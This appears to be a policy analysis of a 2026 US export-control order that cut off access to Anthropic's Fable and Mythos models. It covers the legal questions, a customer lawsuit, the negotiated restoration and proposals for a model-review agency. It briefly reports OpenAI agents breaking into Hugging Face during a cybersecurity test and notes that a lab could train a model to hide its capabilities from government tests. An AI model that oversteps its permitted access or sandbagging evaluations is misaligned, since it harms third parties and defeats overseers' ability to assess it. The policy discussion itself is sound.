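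Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and officials may have worried less about what Amazon's researchers had found than about what someone else might find with the same method. Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether any outsider had checked them.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to the department's testing centre, CAISI.

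His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". The two statements could both be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but this gap was serious, or if it formed its opinion after June 12. It is also possible that Lutnick acted before his own experts had finished checking Amazon's claim.

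Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now switch off an American model whenever somebody reported a flaw. Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic, though nobody has shown that this was the motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order on social media.

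### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the engineer may have exported it to Brazil. Lawyers call this a "deemed export": the release, within the United States, of controlled technology or source code (the instructions a programmer writes) to a person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence.

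BIS keeps a public list of items that need a licence. It can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company by private letter, effective immediately and without asking for public comment. Officials had previously used these "is informed" letters to help block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

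Biden's officials had added model weights to the public list shortly before leaving office, as part of a wider rule on AI exports. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. Chris McGuire, one of Buchanan's early colleagues at the White House, pointed out to ChinaTalk that the administration had now invented new controls on models while not enforcing the old ones.

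Whether the new ones were legal depends largely on what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered several possibilities:

| What counts as the export | Whom a licence rule would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can get at them | The weights stay on the company's servers, so ordinary customers never receive them |
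| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign customers who obtain them | Most answers are harmless, and filters may stop the others |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign customer | Export controls have not traditionally covered the use of online software |

A rule about model weights has the strongest legal basis, but it would have affected almost none of Anthropic's customers. Rozenshtein thought it could also do harm, because it would exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

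The letter went much further, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found its legal basis "novel and uncertain". A customer sends Fable a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release either. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes opinions from 2009 and 2011 in which BIS decided that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of what its customers made with it.

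The government's best reply is that a Chinese lab might copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on millions of Fable's answers, without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this, so it could not easily dismiss the danger.

But export law already deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules on deemed exports still leave object code out. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it probably does not make sharing a chatbot's answers one either. The distillation argument would also apply to every American lab that sells its models online, and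 officials reportedly had no plans to restrict the other labs.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that officials already have.

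Lutnick's choice of rules raised other doubts. One rule covered military intelligence users from a fixed group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to people of every foreign nationality. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether he had judged every lab's models by the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

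In a partial answer at the July hearing, Kessler said that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, not letters that impose a licence requirement. That may be true of an ordinary "is informed" letter, but it does not settle whether the power over emerging technologies, which the members had specifically asked about, comes with extra duties.

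### The lawsuit and the return of the models

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its product on Fable 5, brought the first legal challenge to the order, which was meant to keep technology away from foreigners. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control law and violated its contractual right to use the model.

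Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge never ruled on whether using a model is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

Anthropic's engineers began meeting officials almost daily rather than waiting for the courts. By June 26, Lutnick was satisfied enough to let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

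Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, summed up the result in the title of its piece, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

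Anthropic also trained a new classifier, with the government's help, to filter requests to Fable. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the few remaining cases, the model might reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which Anthropic accepted in order to end a ban over abilities it considered routine.

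Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent, but that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. He had seen this happen with satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment. In June, some European lawmakers said that Washington's ability to shut off a model showed why Europe needed its own AI.

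### A voluntary review that companies could hardly refuse

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that rejected compulsory licensing. He had planned to sign it at a ceremony on May 21, but his staff postponed the ceremony because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

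The order and the letter are legally compatible, because Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), only rules itself out as the authority for licences. Officials could still rely on another law, and Lutnick used export control law. The distinction probably made little difference to a company deciding whether to release a model.

Trump had the NSA director decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A lab could ask whether a model it was developing qualified for the early government review, and work with officials to choose which hospitals, banks or other organisations also got early access to the model. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security led the work. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, was only one of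 the bodies they had to consult.

Trump also told the Treasury to work with companies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI can now find flaws faster than engineers can repair them, so somebody has to check which are real, decide which are most urgent and keep teams from duplicating work. Companies did not have to take part, but those that did could give officials an early view of what the models were finding. Anthropic agreed to join.

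The agencies had until August 1 to design the review. On August 4, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in Washington to go over a draft, which the White House did not plan to publish. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only the companies that might take part would know the details.

The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a lab could train a model to do well on them or to hide what it can do. That reason does not apply to the rest of the procedure. The government could tell start-ups and members of Congress how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal without revealing anything useful for hacking.

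In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during a lab's own testing, so a government review shortly before release would not necessarily have prevented it. The day after the August meeting, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The companies also wanted to keep receiving federal contracts.

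In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public launch because the government asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Officials didn't need a letter or a law to get OpenAI to comply, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best models because, by the government's account, it had refused a similar request.

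In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. He expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but told the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Competitors of a company that gets such a letter have to guess what officials want.

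### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre

The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members included Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over the limits on military use. Michael vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

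Michael's threat was broader than the reasons Lutnick had given in June, which concerned the danger that foreign military intelligence would use two particular models. A company can fail to cooperate in many ways that have nothing to do with foreigners, such as refusing a contract term. If officials used export controls to punish that, a court would probably ask whether they were really concerned about exports. But the threat can work without reaching a court, because a lab might lose weeks of sales before a judge hears its case.

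CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing body, had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that the center's staff had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office as well.

The arrangement could help testers get alarming findings to the president's staff quickly, and a small centre may need the White House's support to get help from larger agencies. But the centre's findings are valuable mainly because people trust them. If CAISSI calls a lab's safeguards inadequate, the lab needs to know that the testers reached that opinion themselves, and so does the public if CAISSI clears a company that is on good terms with the president. The centre still had no law of its own to protect it.

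### Should Congress create a review agency?

Rasser wanted Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own legal powers, enough funding, and protection from industry and politicians. It would apply the same procedure to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose models raised similar concerns. He also wanted it to work towards agreements under which allied governments would recognise each other's reviews.

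Rasser's main complaint about June was that officials had no option between doing nothing and a near-total ban. An agency could have started with a smaller remedy, such as setting a deadline for repairing the safeguard or temporarily limiting access to vetted users. The Commerce Department settled on something like the second remedy on June 26, after two weeks of talks. Rasser's proposed agency would also have emergency powers, which it would need because a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm while officials held hearings.

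Anthropic had asked for something similar. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei called two days before Lutnick's letter for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI research that could speed up the other dangers. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rasser said he was not simply backing Anthropic's proposal.

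A common objection is that the big labs would capture such an agency and use it against smaller competitors. Rasser replied that the existing system is already captured, because officials acted on one company's unconfirmed claims about another. "Captured" may be too strong a word. Amazon invests in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want Fable switched off, although it also makes its own models. The events of June show more clearly that the government could not quickly check a company's claims. An agency with good testers would help with that, whether or not anyone had tried to capture it.

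It could still become dependent on the labs in less obvious ways. Besides competing with them for staff, it might have to borrow their computers. As part of its June settlement, Anthropic offered government testers "a significant compute allocation". The offer is generous and probably useful, but inspectors may find it harder to criticise a company they rely on for equipment. Congress could avoid this by paying for the computers itself.

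Politicisation is a harder problem. A president who dislikes a lab could appoint an agency head who shares that opinion and try to dismiss officials who resist. No law can rule this out, but one could require the agency to publish its standards, give written reasons and let the company respond before imposing any lasting restriction. A judge could then compare the decision with the published standards. In June, Anthropic had no published standard to point to, and its competitors could not tell whether their own models would pass.

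In June, a critic writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis pointed out another weakness, which was that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and then acted against it within a day of Amazon's complaint. A review agency would have to decide when it could withdraw its approval. If it could do so whenever someone found a new way around a safeguard, companies would have little certainty, because Anthropic expects people to keep finding them. The first review would have to catch every problem if approval could never be withdrawn.

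Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began working on a common scale for rating how serious such a discovery is. Their proposed rating depends on how much the discovery adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Officials could use the scale to decide when to act. The scores would be more convincing if government testers assigned them, since each company has a reason to call its own flaws minor.

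On the day Lutnick lifted the restrictions, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Congress had passed a licensing law for nuclear reactors in 1954 but had passed no equivalent for frontier models by December 2026.

### What the government had gained by December

The government gained the most in its ability to steer AI labs. In 2024, AISI could test a model but could not delay it. In June 2026, Commerce got two Anthropic models switched off worldwide with one letter, and Anthropic had to change its safeguards to restore them. OpenAI then delayed a model at the government's request. These interventions took very little effort and affected labs' products far more than anything Biden's officials had done.

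Export controls are a crude power, though, because they let officials interrupt a lab's sales but not decide what it trains next. They are strongest against an American company that runs its models on its own servers and would suffer if it lost its customers. They do much less about models whose weights anyone can already download. Andrew Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain such a model once it is public. Export controls also do nothing about a model that a Chinese lab makes and releases.

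The government's access to AI models also improved, though unevenly. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, and said its engineers would help with the tests. Other labs could use the voluntary review, and had a strong incentive to do so after June. But the government, which had used threats to get access from labs, had lost some of its access to Claude in the Pentagon dispute.

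Officials' visibility into the labs changed less. They may learn a good deal from the NSA's classified tests about what a finished model can do, and Anthropic now has to report malicious activity. Biden's reporting duty would have required every lab to disclose its training plans, but no federal rule in force did so. The July break-in also showed that something important can happen during a lab's own tests, and officials depend largely on the company to tell them about it.

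Funding hardly changed. Private investors still paid for frontier models, and most of the money officials requested was for enforcement. BIS asked to increase its enforcement budget, which covers all its enforcement work and not just AI, from $122 million to $301 million.

Officials therefore had more power over the labs than in 2024, but they still got much of their information from companies. In June, Amazon found the flaw, and Anthropic compared it with what other models could do and fixed it. CAISI's tests were the main publicly known independent check, and by November its testers reported to the White House.
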